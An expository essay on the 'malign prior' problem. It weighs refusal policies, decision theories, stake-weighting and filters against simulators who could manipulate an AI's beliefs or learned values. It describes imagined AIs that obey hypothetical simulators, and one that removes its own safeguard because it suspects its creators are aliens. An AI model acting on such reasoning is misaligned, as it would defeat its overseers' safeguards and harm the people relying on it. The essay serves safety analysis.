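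The participant adds that an agent's world model includes a rough model of the agent itself, which affects the worlds it expects to find itself in. An agent that knows it takes one box in Newcomb's problem thinks it very unlikely that the predictor expected it to take both. An agent that knows it would refuse should likewise think it unlikely that simulators would copy it to make it obey. If this is right, a policy of refusing changes the agent's forecast as well as its action, while a fixed rule against large transfers changes only its action.

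### The formal sketch

The participant later put the idea into symbols. A is the agent making the decision, and M is an agent with different goals that could exist in a much simpler world. O is everything A has observed. Write q for the real world and s for the world in which M has decided to simulate all of A's observations in order to invade A's prior. M is malign with respect to A if

p(q | O) < p(s | O)

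so that, given what A has seen, the simulators' world is more probable than the real one.

M simulates A only if it expects to gain influence over A, so the right-hand side should depend on how A makes decisions. The sketch represents this with L, a logical counterfactual operation that A could use. The probability of s given O and L is highest when L takes M's simulation into account, and is 0 when L leaves it out. If L₀ is an operation that leaves it out, then

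p(s | O, L₀) = 0 < p(q | O, L₀)

The inequality now points the other way, so M is no longer malign with respect to A.

Most of these symbols have a clear enough informal meaning, but L and L₀ do not. A critic takes a logical counterfactual to be a model of the world with one fact changed and the consequences worked out. The critic asks which fact L changes, and what leaving out M's simulation could mean for an agent that has to trust its own world model. The participant replies that nobody has formalised logical decision theory and that a comment is not the place to do it. Until somebody does, p(s | O, L) has no definite value, because L is an operation, not an event with its own probability.

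The zero is also an assumption, and it holds only if M knows A's policy for certain and has no other reason to simulate A. Suppose the malign hypothesis starts with about a million times the weight of the true one, as in the earlier table of description lengths. If refusing makes simulation a thousand times less likely, the malign hypothesis still has about a thousand times the weight of the true one. By the sketch's definition, M stays malign unless refusing makes simulation about a million times less likely.

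### The simulation game

Suppose that simulating an agent costs the simulators 1 unit and that they gain 100 if the real agent complies. Their profits are then:

| | Agent complies | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate | 99 | −1 |
| Don't simulate | 0 | 0 |

Simulators who know that an agent refuses lose 1 by simulating it, so they leave it alone.

But the simulators may be unable to tell agents apart. If a fraction c of agents comply, simulating everyone gives an average net gain of 100c − 1 per agent, which is positive when more than 1 percent comply. If 20 of 1,000 agents comply, the simulators use 1,000 units of resources to simulate them all and get 2,000 back. If one of the 20 switches to refusing, they get 1,900 back, which is still far more than the 1,000 they use. They stop only when fewer than 10 agents comply.

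A single agent's refusal therefore may not protect it from being simulated. Refusing still protects the real agent's money, since the simulators can't make the real agent hand it over. But the agent can no longer use the fact that it would refuse as evidence that it is probably not in a simulation. The simulators treat it like an agent that complies, and any punishment they have planned will fall on its simulated copies.

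The 1 percent threshold comes from the invented figures, and the real threshold could be far lower. Arbital describes simulators gaining the whole future that an AI would otherwise control, in exchange for a much smaller amount of resources. Matolcsi points out that simulators could save resources by simulating only the decision maker and its observations, without the planet around it. If the gain is a billion times the resources spent, simulating every agent is worthwhile even if only one in a billion complies.

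Most of the cost may lie in running enough copies to affect an agent's beliefs, so simulators could also run one copy of each agent first, as a trial, to see whether it complies. If a trial costs 0.01, testing all 1,000 agents costs 10, and fully simulating only the 20 that comply costs another 20. The profit rises from 1,000 to 1,970, and the 980 refusers are simulated only once each. A refusal policy therefore works best against simulators that run trials. But a trial predicts the real agent's decision only if the copy can't tell the trial from the real situation, so a refuser can't conclude that nobody is simulating it.

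The plan that uses the fewest resources is to make the agent expect simulations that nobody runs, and Arbital notes that a distant superintelligence would prefer this. A participant in the discussion there replies that an agent with a good enough model of the superintelligence would realize the simulations weren't being run, and that the superintelligence would then run real ones. An agent with a poor model may fear simulations that don't exist. It would then lose nothing by refusing, but it has no way to know that.

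### Where the agent's picture of the game comes from

The agent needs a model of the game to work out that refusing is worthwhile, and the critic objects that this model comes from the same suspect prior. Suppose the hospital agent's leading hypothesis is that simulators have already copied every agent for reasons of their own and will punish refusers no matter what. The agent then concludes that refusing deters nobody. Simulators who can choose what a hypothesis predicts would prefer it to describe them as impossible to deter.

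The participant answers that the agent gets its picture of the decision problem from its logical counterfactuals, just as causal and evidential agents get theirs from their own ways of working out what would happen if they took an action. The critic replies that the agent still has to learn which problem it faces.

A better defence of the policy is that simulators control what their hypothesis predicts but not how much weight it gets. Whether a civilisation wastes resources on agents that never obey depends on how civilisations develop, and those that spread across their worlds probably did so without much waste. If so, worlds with undeterrable simulators should be rarer than worlds with simulators that can be deterred, and an agent could work this out without trusting anything the simulators tell it. The agent would still be relying on its own estimate of which civilisations are common,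 and the defence is only as good as the part of the mixture that supplies this estimate. It therefore helps an agent much more when malign hypotheses are in the minority than when they have taken over.

### Simulators who would act anyway

Some simulators might have reasons to run a simulation that don't depend on whether the agent obeys. Matolcsi suggests that an advanced civilisation might simulate young ones to learn how they think, or for entertainment. Once the simulation is running, the extra resources needed to add a demand fall from 1, in the game's terms, to nearly 0. The demand is then worthwhile at almost any rate of compliance.

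In the simplified hospital case, the malign hypothesis has a weight of one in a million, and the agent should comply unless that weight is below about one in a billion. If a policy of refusing would prevent 99 percent of the simulations, the weight falls only to one in a hundred million, and the agent should still comply. If it would prevent 99.99 percent, the weight falls to one in ten billion, and the agent should refuse. The choice therefore depends on how many simulators would act despite the policy, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

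The usual reply is that an agent should distinguish simulators it can deter from those it can't. If the agent's policy doesn't affect what the simulators do, there is no strategic reason to defy them. This is consistent, but it means that the agent will obey in exactly the cases where the malign hypothesis describes its simulators as indifferent to its policy. A stricter reply is that giving in to any simulators raises the rate of compliance and so attracts others who do respond to incentives, much as paying off one band of raiders attracts more. That gives the agent some reason to refuse even the indifferent ones, as long as the losses they threaten aren't too large.

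### Offers and threats

An agent that refused every proposal from a more powerful party would miss some good bargains, so most defenders of the policy want it to cover only threats. One way to define a threat is as a proposal that its makers would have no reason to make to an agent that refuses, and that leaves the agent worse off than if they had never made it. A demand for payment backed by a threat to burn down a hospital meets both conditions, but an offer to build a second hospital in return for payment fails the second, because the agent is better off for having received it.

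Simulators can exploit this by rewarding copies that send the reserve away instead of punishing copies that keep it. The real hospital is outside the simulation, so it never receives the reward and loses the same amount it would have lost to a threat.

It is also hard to say what the agent should compare the proposal with. Suppose the simulators create a copy of the agent and will switch it off unless it obeys. This is a threat compared with an undisturbed life, but an offer compared with never having existed. Because the simulators choose how the simulation normally runs, they can make a punishment look like the withdrawal of a benefit. An agent could refuse offers as well as threats, and its designers would probably be glad that it did if its prior exaggerates the simulators' importance. But the agent would use that same prior to value the offers, so it would think it was giving up good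 bargains.

### Who commits first

The simulators could also bind themselves to simulate and punish every agent that refuses, even at a loss. Suppose the agent loses 10 by complying and 50 if punished. If the agent treats the simulators' commitment as fixed, it does better by complying, and the simulators earn 99. If the simulators treat the agent's refusal as fixed, they don't commit, because they would only lose 1 by doing so. If both sides bind themselves without regard to the other, the simulators lose only 1, while the agent loses 50. Each side therefore wants the other to adapt to its commitment.

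People can often tell which of them committed first by comparing dates, but an agent and a manipulator in separate worlds have no common clock. Who counts as first depends instead on whose reasoning treats the other's choice as given. If the agent thinks "they have committed, so I must give in", it gives the manipulator a reason to commit. If the agent instead thinks that the manipulator would have committed only if it expected the agent to give in, and refuses, then committing was a mistake.

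Updateless decision theory favours the second line of thought, because it chooses a policy before taking account of what the simulators have done. But the simulators may be updateless too. Arbital considers a distant superintelligence that treats its own choices as logically connected with the agent's model of those choices. Two such reasoners can each try to settle their policy before considering the other's. There is no general answer to which of them succeeds, because there is no agreed account of logical counterfactuals.

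An agent might do best here by being too simple to follow the simulators' reasoning, because they can't gain by committing to punish it if it will never work out that they have made that commitment.

### Declining to model the simulators

In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky advises designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about alien civilisations at all. The page lists four dangers of thinking about them. A hostile mind that the AI models in detail might escape from the model and take control. The AI might come to believe that it is in a simulation and that the simulators choose what causes its experiences. It might give in to blackmail, for example by secretly changing its goals because a simulated mind would otherwise do something terrible. It might also wrong the aliens, if its model of them were detailed enough to be conscious.

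The advice fits how the attack is supposed to work. According to Arbital, the immediate harm comes from the agent's own model of the distant superintelligence. The attack should succeed by default against an AI that reasons about the causes of its observations, has preferences that depend on its beliefs about those causes, and expects distant superintelligences to care about its part of the universe and to use logical decision theories, which include updateless decision theory. An AI that never considers distant superintelligences does not meet the last condition.

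Yudkowsky admits that the advice is hard to carry out, because a capable AI would normally come across the question, for instance when asking why astronomers have seen no sign of aliens. A commenter on Arbital thinks it futile to keep a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that people can imagine, and is more optimistic about other ways to prevent the problem. Another objection, under the page that gives the advice, is that an AI with enough computing power to model such minds will also think about how to think, so what matters is whether it judges its own robustness correctly. The reply there is that the worry concerns an AI that deliberately uses only a fraction of its abilities, and that a hostile mind inside it could be smaller and still do great damage because it would use all of its own.

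An agent seems to need some model of simulators to avoid modelling them, and how much it needs depends on who applies the rule. If the designers keep the topic out of the agent's reasoning, they do the modelling and the agent needs none. If the agent has to stop by itself, it must recognise the topic early from a simple sign, such as the thought that a powerful stranger is predicting it. People can similarly recognise a chain letter and throw it away without studying the curse. If the agent first works out what the simulators want, what they will offer and whether they are bluffing, it has already done the modelling that the rule was meant to prevent.

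Even early recognition fails against a black-box forecast, because "most actions lead to −10¹⁰" doesn't mention aliens, so the rule has nothing to detect. It also fails for an agent that literally runs every program in its mixture, because simulators appear inside one of those programs without the agent ever deciding to think about them.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* uses an imagined case to raise a further difficulty. A well-intentioned AI reads a science fiction story about a mysterious criminal who may be sending signals from outside the Earth. It realises that it has to check whether its creators are human, rather than assume it as people do with one another. While checking, it finds that it can't think clearly about distant superintelligences. The block looks like a well-meant safeguard, but alien superintelligences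 would install the same block if they had already taken over the AI and were posing as its creators. The AI therefore feels obliged to remove it. The essay concludes that designers should make the AI resistant to such manipulation instead of keeping it ignorant, but its author doesn't know how to do this and offers only this one scenario. The scenario also depends on the AI being able and willing to edit its own safeguards, which designers might prevent.

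### Why causal decision theory gives no immunity

Wyeth thinks a causal agent will only "pay rent" to the universe it believes it is in, because it makes no bargains with minds it can't affect. The other participant in that exchange agrees that a causal agent never tries to influence distant minds, but denies that this stops those minds from influencing the agent.

Take the causal agent from the earlier example, which is 99.9 percent sure that it is one of the simulators' copies. If it is the real agent, obeying costs 1,000. If it is a copy and ignores the simulators, they take away 10. Then

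EU(obey) = 0.001 × (−1,000) = −1

EU(ignore) = 0.999 × (−10) = −9.99

so the agent obeys. It has the same kind of reason for this as an employee has to please an employer. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent can choose without knowing what is in the closed box. Here, obeying is better for a copy and ignoring is better for the real agent, so the probabilities decide, and the probabilities are what the simulators have influenced.

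The causal agent can't use the refusal policy, because nothing it does now will affect the simulators' decision to copy it. They have already decided, or are deciding in a world it can't reach. The agent also has no reason to commit to refusing in advance, unless it thinks it might be the copy that the simulators consult before deciding.

An updateless agent compares whole policies. Suppose simulators threaten to punish copies of the agent that disobey, but would run those copies, 999 for each real agent, only if the agent's policy was to obey. The real agent would lose 1,000 by obeying and nothing by ignoring the threat, since there would be no copies to punish, so the updateless agent ignores it. But if the simulators instead give a reward of 10 to every copy that obeys, a policy of obeying is worth 999 × 10 − 1,000, or 8,990, to an agent that values its copies' rewards as much as its own.

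| | Causal agent | Updateless agent that values its copies equally |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that ignore the simulators lose 10 | Obeys | Ignores |
| Copies that obey the simulators gain 10 | Obeys | Obeys |

In this example, changing the agent's decision theory helps only against threats. It might help more if the agent cared mainly about what happens outside simulations, but that agent would have different values.

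The two participants also dispute how much depends on the prior. Wyeth's critic argues that any prior that is wrong by a few orders of magnitude will probably give too much weight to some worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could notice the error and exploit it. Wyeth replies that the obstacles simulators face under the universal prior should also hinder them under many other priors, and that designers could avoid this particular error with a prior that gives simulations little weight. Wyeth also expects experience to correct a causal agent that is wrong about which universe it is in. The critic answers that experience can't do this while the simulations look exactly like the real world, and that by the time they differ, the agent may already have done something irreversible.

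### Wyeth's case against early updatelessness

Refusal depends on choosing a policy from the prior, so defenders of refusal need the updateless approach or something close to it. In July 2025, Wyeth argued that this approach brings back the problem it was supposed to solve.

In Wyeth's example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor offers the agent $10. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have turned down the $10 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of turning down the $10 has an expected value of $500, and a policy of taking it has an expected value of $5. An updateless agent therefore turns down the $10 even when it can see that the coin has landed tails, although the $1,000 is paid only in the heads world, which doesn't exist.

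Wyeth calls this a tax and thinks it can be worth accepting. An agent that expects to face such predictors has good reason to commit itself beforehand, using what it knows at the time. However, Wyeth objects to building an agent that honours every commitment it would have made before it knew anything. If its prior is something like the Solomonoff prior, every computable world with a suitable offer can tax it. Its designers bear the losses even though they already know that they don't live in most of those worlds. Wyeth concludes that such an agent is malign in about the same sense as the prior.

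In one respect, an updateless agent is even more exposed to manipulation than one that updates. Simulators who want to influence an agent that updates have to reproduce everything it has seen, because otherwise Bayes' rule eliminates their hypothesis. An updateless agent evaluates policies with the original weights, so its observations never eliminate a hypothesis. Suppose a strange world starts with a weight of 0.2 and the real one with 0.8. An agent that updates can ignore the strange world once its observations rule it out, but an updateless agent will always be willing to give up as much as 250 in the real world if the strange world's inhabitants would reward that policy with 1,000.

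Abram Demski gives a similar example in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. An agent's prior gives equal probability to being on Earth and to being in a world of lizards who admire agents that update and richly reward anyone whose policy is to do so. An updateless agent on Earth may then refuse to pay in the problems that updateless decision theory was invented to handle, because it wants to please the lizards even though it can see that it is on Earth.

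In an earlier essay, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth asks how far back the imagined commitments should go and finds that the theory's supporters do not agree. On the most demanding view, the agent should honour commitments from before its creation, in case somebody considered its code when deciding whether to create it. It would then have to choose using only what it could know about the universe through pure reason. Wei Dai's version treats mathematical beliefs the same way, and Wyeth thinks an agent could therefore follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

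Wyeth recommends that agents keep updating at least until they know more than their designers do. Even an agent that starts out updating may make itself updateless in its first moments, when it still knows almost nothing. To guard against this, designers could deny it the ability to rewrite itself until it knows more than they do, or give it a prior that makes early self-modification look unattractive. Wyeth also expects agents that commit too early to lose out to agents that learn first. If an agent that committed too early became powerful anyway, Wyeth would count that as a failure of alignment, because the agent would keep favoring its prior over the evidence, to its designers' detriment.

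### The updateless theorist's answer

The standard answer is that the prior is at fault. Demski has an imaginary critic argue that an updateless agent departs from the best action in its actual situation only when its prior gives it a good reason. The critic would therefore give an AI exactly its designers' own prior. An AI with a broader prior would make sacrifices for worlds the designers don't believe in, and one with too much knowledge built into its prior would miss bargains they would endorse. An AI with the designers' prior would still make sacrifices, but only for worlds the designers considered worth them.

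The critic also objects to Wyeth's alternative, arguing that an agent that updates will want to turn itself into one that doesn't, so designers might as well build the updateless agent from the start. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would want to stay as it is. One with a broad prior might see that it was failing to learn, and so change itself too.

A commenter on Demski's essay doubts that updating makes much difference. Suppose an updating agent has a strong prior belief in a God who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. It will avoid apples all its life, because no observation will change its mind. A reasonable prior would give such a God very little weight, and would help an updateless agent just as much. Demski accepts the comparison but thinks the updateless agent is worse off. Evidence can count against some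 of an updating agent's strange hypotheses, and designers can correct its estimates directly, but neither changes the original weights that an updateless agent uses.

The apple case more closely resembles a malign hypothesis that has fitted every observation so far. Updating rules out the lizards, who made no attempt to imitate life on Earth, but not simulators who copied the agent's observations faithfully.

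Demski also considers limiting how much any one world can take from the agent. Suppose an agent has $500 and loses a coin toss, after which a predictor asks it for $100 up to five times. For each payment the agent would make, the predictor would have given it $10,000 had the coin landed the other way. An updateless agent that maximizes expected dollars pays all five times. The agent could instead treat the two outcomes as parties to a bargain and choose the policy that maximizes the product of its final wealth in each. Paying twice leaves $300 in one and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times gives 6,100,000 and paying five times gives zero, so the agent pays only twice. A rule like this might prevent one world from taking unlimited amounts from the agent. Demski describes it as a rough idea that still needs working out.

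A more basic problem with the advice to use the designers' own prior is that they don't know what it is. Demski imagines that they have narrowed it down to two candidates, and that an updateless AI giving each an even chance would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. The imaginary critic concedes that the AI should then learn which candidate is right and act on that. Wyeth, too, thinks that sharing the designers' decision theory wouldn't be enough unless the AI's prior was almost identical to theirs. So the AI has to update at least on what its designers' prior is, and it will interpret the evidence using whatever prior they first gave it.

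## Weighing hypotheses by what is at stake

An agent could also keep its beliefs but decline to act on them. Suppose it thinks it is almost certainly one of the simulators' copies. If it is, its choice affects a small simulation that will soon end, but if it isn't, the same choice may affect a whole civilisation. An agent that cares about what happens in the world rather than about predicting its own observations might then act as if it were outside any simulation, because its choice matters far more there.

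David Matolcsi makes this argument in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, which begins with a story about a machine that answers a question honestly and does great harm.

### The Oracle and the alien treaty

In the story, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that always tries its best to predict the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory, and people must either go to war or give in. For each option, they ask the Oracle how likely it is that, ten years from now, humanity's President will approve of how they handled the crisis.

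War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation, because humans would almost certainly win and the demands are burdensome and unjust. But the Oracle also considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulating only an Oracle and its observations takes little compute, so there could be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one that faces such a decision. The Oracle therefore concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

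The Oracle decides that the simulators probably want to influence real Oracles, and through them the people who rely on their predictions. To work out what the simulators would like those people to do, it estimates which civilisations are likely to arise across many universes. It finds that the aliens' values are more common than human values, so most simulators would like the aliens to gain power. In their simulations, the President later approves if the Oracle recommended giving in and disapproves if it recommended war. The Oracle therefore answers that giving in is more likely to win approval, and humanity hands over the territory.

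A commenter thinks the Oracle made an elementary error in concluding that it was in a simulation. Matolcsi replies that most beings in the Oracle's position are in simulations, and that it honestly reported what it expected to observe. But that expectation is wrong in the one case where there is real territory to lose.

Another commenter objects that simulators are as likely to want one thing as its opposite, so their wishes should cancel out. Matolcsi agrees that the guess about alien values is speculative. But nearly all simulators would like people to hand power to an AI that finds out what simulators want and then serves them. Their wishes don't cancel out on that question, which matters much more than a border.

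### What went wrong

One of Matolcsi's two explanations is that the Oracle and the people should assign different probabilities to being in this kind of simulation. A poor farmer, whose planet the treaty gives to the aliens, protests that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him. Simulators who copy only the Oracle never create anyone in the farmer's position, so the farmer has evidence, which the Oracle lacks, that he is not in such a simulation.

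Kosoy makes a similar point about the wizards' story in the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The powerful being has much more reason to suspect simulators than a milkmaid in the same world does. Kosoy suspects, but has not proved, that the two would reach the same beliefs if their hypotheses described only the physical world, without referring directly to each agent's own actions and observations.

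Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability when people needed an expected value. Even if the Oracle assumed that humans exist alongside it, simulators could simulate the whole Earth, which would take few resources compared with those in a universe's future. The Oracle and the humans might therefore all reasonably believe that they were in a simulation. The humans would still have good reason to fight, because outside a simulation control of large parts of the universe depends on where the border runs, whereas inside one they control only the small region the simulators set aside for them.

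One commenter proposes designing the Oracle to give accurate answers to its makers in the unsimulated world and to be indifferent to its accuracy elsewhere. This builds the weighting into the question, but it requires the designers to define "unsimulated", which is hard.

Matolcsi reasons the same way about his own life. Simulators may be especially curious about how young civilisations think about simulations, and few people think about the subject, so he believes someone writing about it alone in a room is probably in a short simulation of that event. He sees a decent chance that a message of thanks will appear in the sky when he finishes, but he wouldn't accept a $100 bet on it, because money is worthless in a simulation that is about to end. Money is worth more in a simulation of the whole Earth, where it can relieve suffering, and most in the unsimulated world, where it might help humanity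 survive. So he bets as if he lived in the unsimulated world, while giving a little weight to large simulations whose results the simulators take seriously.

### How much more the real case must matter

Let r be the weight of the ordinary hypothesis, and suppose malign hypotheses have the rest. Let S be how much better it is to refuse the simulators if the ordinary hypothesis is true, and s how much better it is to comply if a malign one is. The agent refuses if

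r × S > (1 − r) × s

which is the same as S/s > (1 − r)/r.

The value at stake in the treaty can be measured in planet-years, where one planet-year is one flourishing planet for one year. If the border determines the future of 1,000 planets for a million years, S is a billion. If a simulated Earth runs for ten years after the decision, s is at most 10.

| Simulations for each real case | Expected gain from war, if real | Expected loss from war, if simulated | Choice |
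|---|---|---|---|
| One million | about 1,000 | about 10 | War |
| One hundred million | about 10 | about 10 | Either |
| One billion | about 1 | about 10 | Give in |

If malign hypotheses hold all but 2⁻³⁰ of the weight, the real case must matter more than about 1.07 billion times as much as the simulated one. Each halving of the remaining weight doubles this requirement, so at 2⁻⁴⁰ it is about a trillion.

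In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, one writer, probably Christiano, uses the same threshold against a different defence, in which an agent acts only if hypotheses with enough of the weight agree, and otherwise stops. The writer points out that this confidence threshold fails once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 percent of the weight, so designers would have to make sure that the true hypothesis was at most about 30 bits longer than the malign one. Kosoy adds that an agent that stopped at every small disagreement would never do anything, while one that allowed some margin would let the malign hypotheses determine its actions.

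Weighing the stakes has no fixed limit of this kind, because the agent can tolerate a smaller r if S is larger. The 30-bit comment favors this approach, in which an agent chooses by expected utility and uses Solomonoff induction only to work out how its actions affect what it values. Malign hypotheses could then dominate its predictions about its own experiences without dominating its decisions.

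The figures that make simulations probable also help to keep their stakes small, so a ratio of a billion is less extravagant than it may sound. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, an essay of May 2026, Matolcsi considers minds that believe they live in the millennium when their species either spreads to many planets or dies out. Matolcsi calculates that even if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that a spacefaring civilisation uses a billionth of its resources to simulate such minds, the simulated ones would vastly outnumber the real ones. But those simulations would contain only a billionth of the civilisation's resources, and running a million copies with the same resources would make each copy a millionth of the size. The extra copies make an agent more likely to be in a simulation, but they don't increase the total resources that its choices affect there.

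Simulated lives may require far fewer resources than physical ones, but this raises the stakes on both sides, because whoever wins the real territory can run such simulations there too.

### Agents that get less protection

The argument does not help an agent that values only its own rewards, as AIXI does, because a reward inside a simulation counts as much as one outside. If the rewards are similar in the two cases, S/s is about 1, and malign hypotheses determine the agent's choice once they have more than half the weight. The Oracle was in the same position, because its makers asked about an observation, the President's approval, which simulators can easily fake.

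Matolcsi has no good answer for selfish people and doubts that ordinary selfishness is coherent once copies are possible. He makes an exception for people who care most about those who resemble them, including all their copies. Such people still want to do the most good for that group, so they have a reason to act where their choices have the largest effects.

An agent with bounded utility also gets less protection, because the bound limits S. Suppose x flourishing planets have a utility of x/(x + 1,000), which never reaches 1. Going from no planets to a trillion adds almost 1, and going from none to one adds about 0.001. The unsimulated choice affects a trillion times as many planets but matters only about 1,000 times as much, so malign hypotheses determine the agent's choice once they have more than about 99.9 percent of the weight. Without the bound, expected utilities under the Solomonoff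 prior may have no definite value, because the payoffs that programs can describe grow much faster than the programs' weights shrink. The agent also becomes vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which someone promises a payoff large enough to make up for its tiny probability.

Simulators can also increase s by promising rewards in their own world, which may be far larger than the simulation. Matolcsi thinks an agent should let such promises influence it, because a real payment is "a fair deal". He would like people to trade with simulators for a reasonable share of the value, rather than hand over everything for one favourable observation, as the Oracle did.

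In the treaty case, war has an expected gain of about 1,000 planet-years if there are a million simulations for each real instance, so simulators must promise each copy roughly that much. Keeping that promise to a million copies would take about a billion planet-years, which is all the simulators stand to gain. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay argues more generally that simulators would use more resources manipulating this kind of agent than they would gain, and would do better to trade. Both sides could still gain from a trade if they wanted different things. But the calculation above assumes that the agent values a planet in the simulators' world exactly as much as a planet in its own.

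### Expected values still need a prior over worlds

A commenter on Matolcsi's essay, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, objects that replacing probabilities with expected values doesn't remove the difficulty. To calculate an action's impact, an agent still needs a prior over the worlds the action might affect.

The choice of prior can greatly change how much the simulators must offer the agent in exchange for influence. In the earlier table of description lengths, the simulators' laws of physics took 40 bits and the laws of the agent's own world took 60. If the agent weights everything in a world by the simplicity of its laws, a planet in the simulators' world counts about a million times as much as one at home. A reward of 950 planet-years there is worth about as much to the agent as a billion planet-years here. The simulators can therefore get the territory by offering roughly a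 millionth of its size, and the agent would consider this an excellent trade. Its designers would see it as a huge loss if they don't believe that simple laws make a planet more valuable.

Infinite universes make this harder. If there are infinitely many real agents and infinitely many simulated ones, an agent can't compare their numbers and has to give them weights that add up to 1. A common proposal gives more weight to moments whose location can be described more briefly. People near a conspicuous object, such as the hottest object in the known universe, would then get more weight because they are easier to locate. Matolcsi finds this theory very strange but has no replacement. If an agent used these weights for its values as well as its predictions, simulators could make their copies both more probable and more important by putting them in easily described places, and the stakes would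 no longer counterbalance the probabilities.

Matolcsi answers the objection by distinguishing a prior over worlds from an agent's belief about which world it is in. Even if there were an objective prior over worlds, simulators could change the agent's belief by making copies. They couldn't change its expected values so easily, because an agent in a tiny simulation has little reason to care about what it does there. Matolcsi thinks there might be an objective fact about how much weight each world has, meaning how real it is. The critic thinks people choose these weights somewhat as they choose ethical views, with some help from mathematics. Another commenter doubts that any coherent set of weights exists in general, which would undermine expected values as well as probabilities.

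*Probabilities are not the right concept* goes further and tries to do without probabilities for questions about simulations. One of its arguments uses the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a coin and put a woman to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she can choose to get a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to get one with probability p from a random number generator. Her probability of heads is supposed to be the value of p at which she finds the two options equally good. If eating two forgotten chocolates is twice as good as eating one, p is 1/3, and if it is no better than eating one, p is about 0.382. Her probability therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

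Matolcsi also considers bets in which the prize is a happy planet appearing somewhere far away. These work well for questions about rain or inflation, but for the question "Am I in a simulation?", the odds depend on whether the planet is supposed to appear inside the simulation or outside it. Matolcsi therefore recommends asking which available action leads to a better world. He still uses probabilities for everyday matters, assuming he isn't in a simulation, and leaves the defence of that assumption to later essays.

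A commenter replies that this is a criticism of particular definitions of probability. One could keep ordinary expected utility and assign zero utility to worlds where the choice makes no difference. The two approaches lead an agent to the same choice, because that choice depends only on the product of weight and utility. Matolcsi accepts that he still needs a way to weigh consequences across infinitely many possible worlds, so Ngo's objection applies to the new approach too.

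### Agents that have to learn what to value

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows what it values. A participant in the 2016 discussion of Christiano's argument accepts that such an agent could behave as if it were outside the simulation. It wouldn't even need updateless decision theory, as long as its choices made much less difference under the simulation hypotheses than under the ordinary ones. But a realistic AI may have to learn what it should value, and simulators can attack that learning process.

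In the participant's example, an alien superintelligence called Mu simulates an AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means it infers what a person wants from what the person does. Under Mu's hypothesis, the AI is watching a "muman", a creature that has Mu's values and pretends to be human in order to take over the learning process. A muman behaves exactly as a human would, so watching it longer doesn't help the AI tell the two apart.

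Under the muman hypothesis, the AI was always supposed to serve Mu. Suppose this hypothesis has a million times the weight of the ordinary one. In the treaty case, the AI could offset that advantage by considering how much more the real decision matters to humans. But if the muman hypothesis is true, human interests aren't the measure of importance, and Mu's plans may matter as much by Mu's standards as the border does by human standards. The stakes are then about equal, so the AI acts on the muman hypothesis because it has more weight. Human values and Mu's values also have no natural common unit, so the designers would have to choose an exchange rate without knowing what Mu wants.

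Christiano suggested that a desperate humanity could use the Solomonoff prior to construct a utility function that would control the entire future. Xu points out that simulators would care about this decision more than almost any other, so the utility function would probably express the wishes of some simulated universe. The 30-bit comment makes the same exception to the case for weighing stakes. If a designer defines an agent's utility by applying Solomonoff induction to the agent's experiences, for instance by having it learn from a human, malign hypotheses regain their advantage.

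Hard-coding an agent's values may not be enough either. *'Value Capture'* describes an attack on an AI that has a hard-coded value function and a separate, superintelligent process that searches for the highest-value output. The attacker tries to make the search process unsure which value function it should maximise, perhaps by running many copies of it with a different value function. A hard-coded value function is therefore safe only if the part of the agent that reasons can be sure which function it is supposed to maximise.

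People seem to resist this kind of attack because they care about particular things, not only abstract descriptions of them. A commenter under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* says that the being in Kosoy's story, if it were like a person, would grow attached to the wizard in front of it as well as to the idea of "whoever summoned me". If these turned out to be different people, it would probably side with the wizard, just as no argument about other universes would persuade the commenter to stab a family member. Kosoy replies that an argument might, if it convincingly showed that the simulators would send the whole family to heaven after the stabbing and to hell without it. Surgeons already cut people open for their own good. Concrete attachments can therefore protect an agent's values but still leave it open to promises and threats about the things it values.

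### Why simulation hypotheses are hard to filter out

Another participant in the discussion of the muman example asked why this was a problem at all. Mu can tamper only with the copies of the AI that Mu simulates. If every copy ignores simulation hypotheses, the AI in the real world will learn human values correctly. The simulated copies will learn the wrong ones, but they control nothing important. The AI doesn't need to know which copy it is, because the same policy works for all of them.

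The answer was that nobody knows how to specify which hypotheses to ignore. The questioner had overlooked that the proposal needs a formal definition of the filter, and accepted the answer.

Telling the agent to discard every program that simulates it may not remove the malign ones, because a malign program may not simulate the agent at the place where the program reads its predictions. A commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* imagines aliens who work out what somebody will observe next and build giant antimatter statues that display the answer. The shortest program might describe the aliens' universe and read the statues. The person isn't inside the statues, so it's unclear whether this counts as a simulation of that person. The commenter also suspects that the best predictors look less like worlds and more like clever reasoners guessing the next bit, and a search for simulated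 worlds might miss those completely.

A filter with a broader definition would also remove true hypotheses. The real world contains computers that run models of people and of other computers, so the agent can't discard every hypothesis that contains a simulation. Its designers may also test it in a simulation before release, and a simulation hypothesis would then be correct. Kosoy imagines a stronger case, in which only the simulation hypothesis explains the exact values of certain physical constants, so an agent with the filter would have to reject its best explanation of the evidence.

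A filter with small gaps could still help an agent that knows its values. Suppose malign hypotheses begin with a million times the weight of the ordinary one, and the filter removes all but a thousandth of that weight. They still outweigh the ordinary hypothesis by a thousand to one, which is harmless if the real case matters a hundred million times as much. In the muman case, where the stakes are about equal, the malign hypotheses would still dominate the agent's decision.

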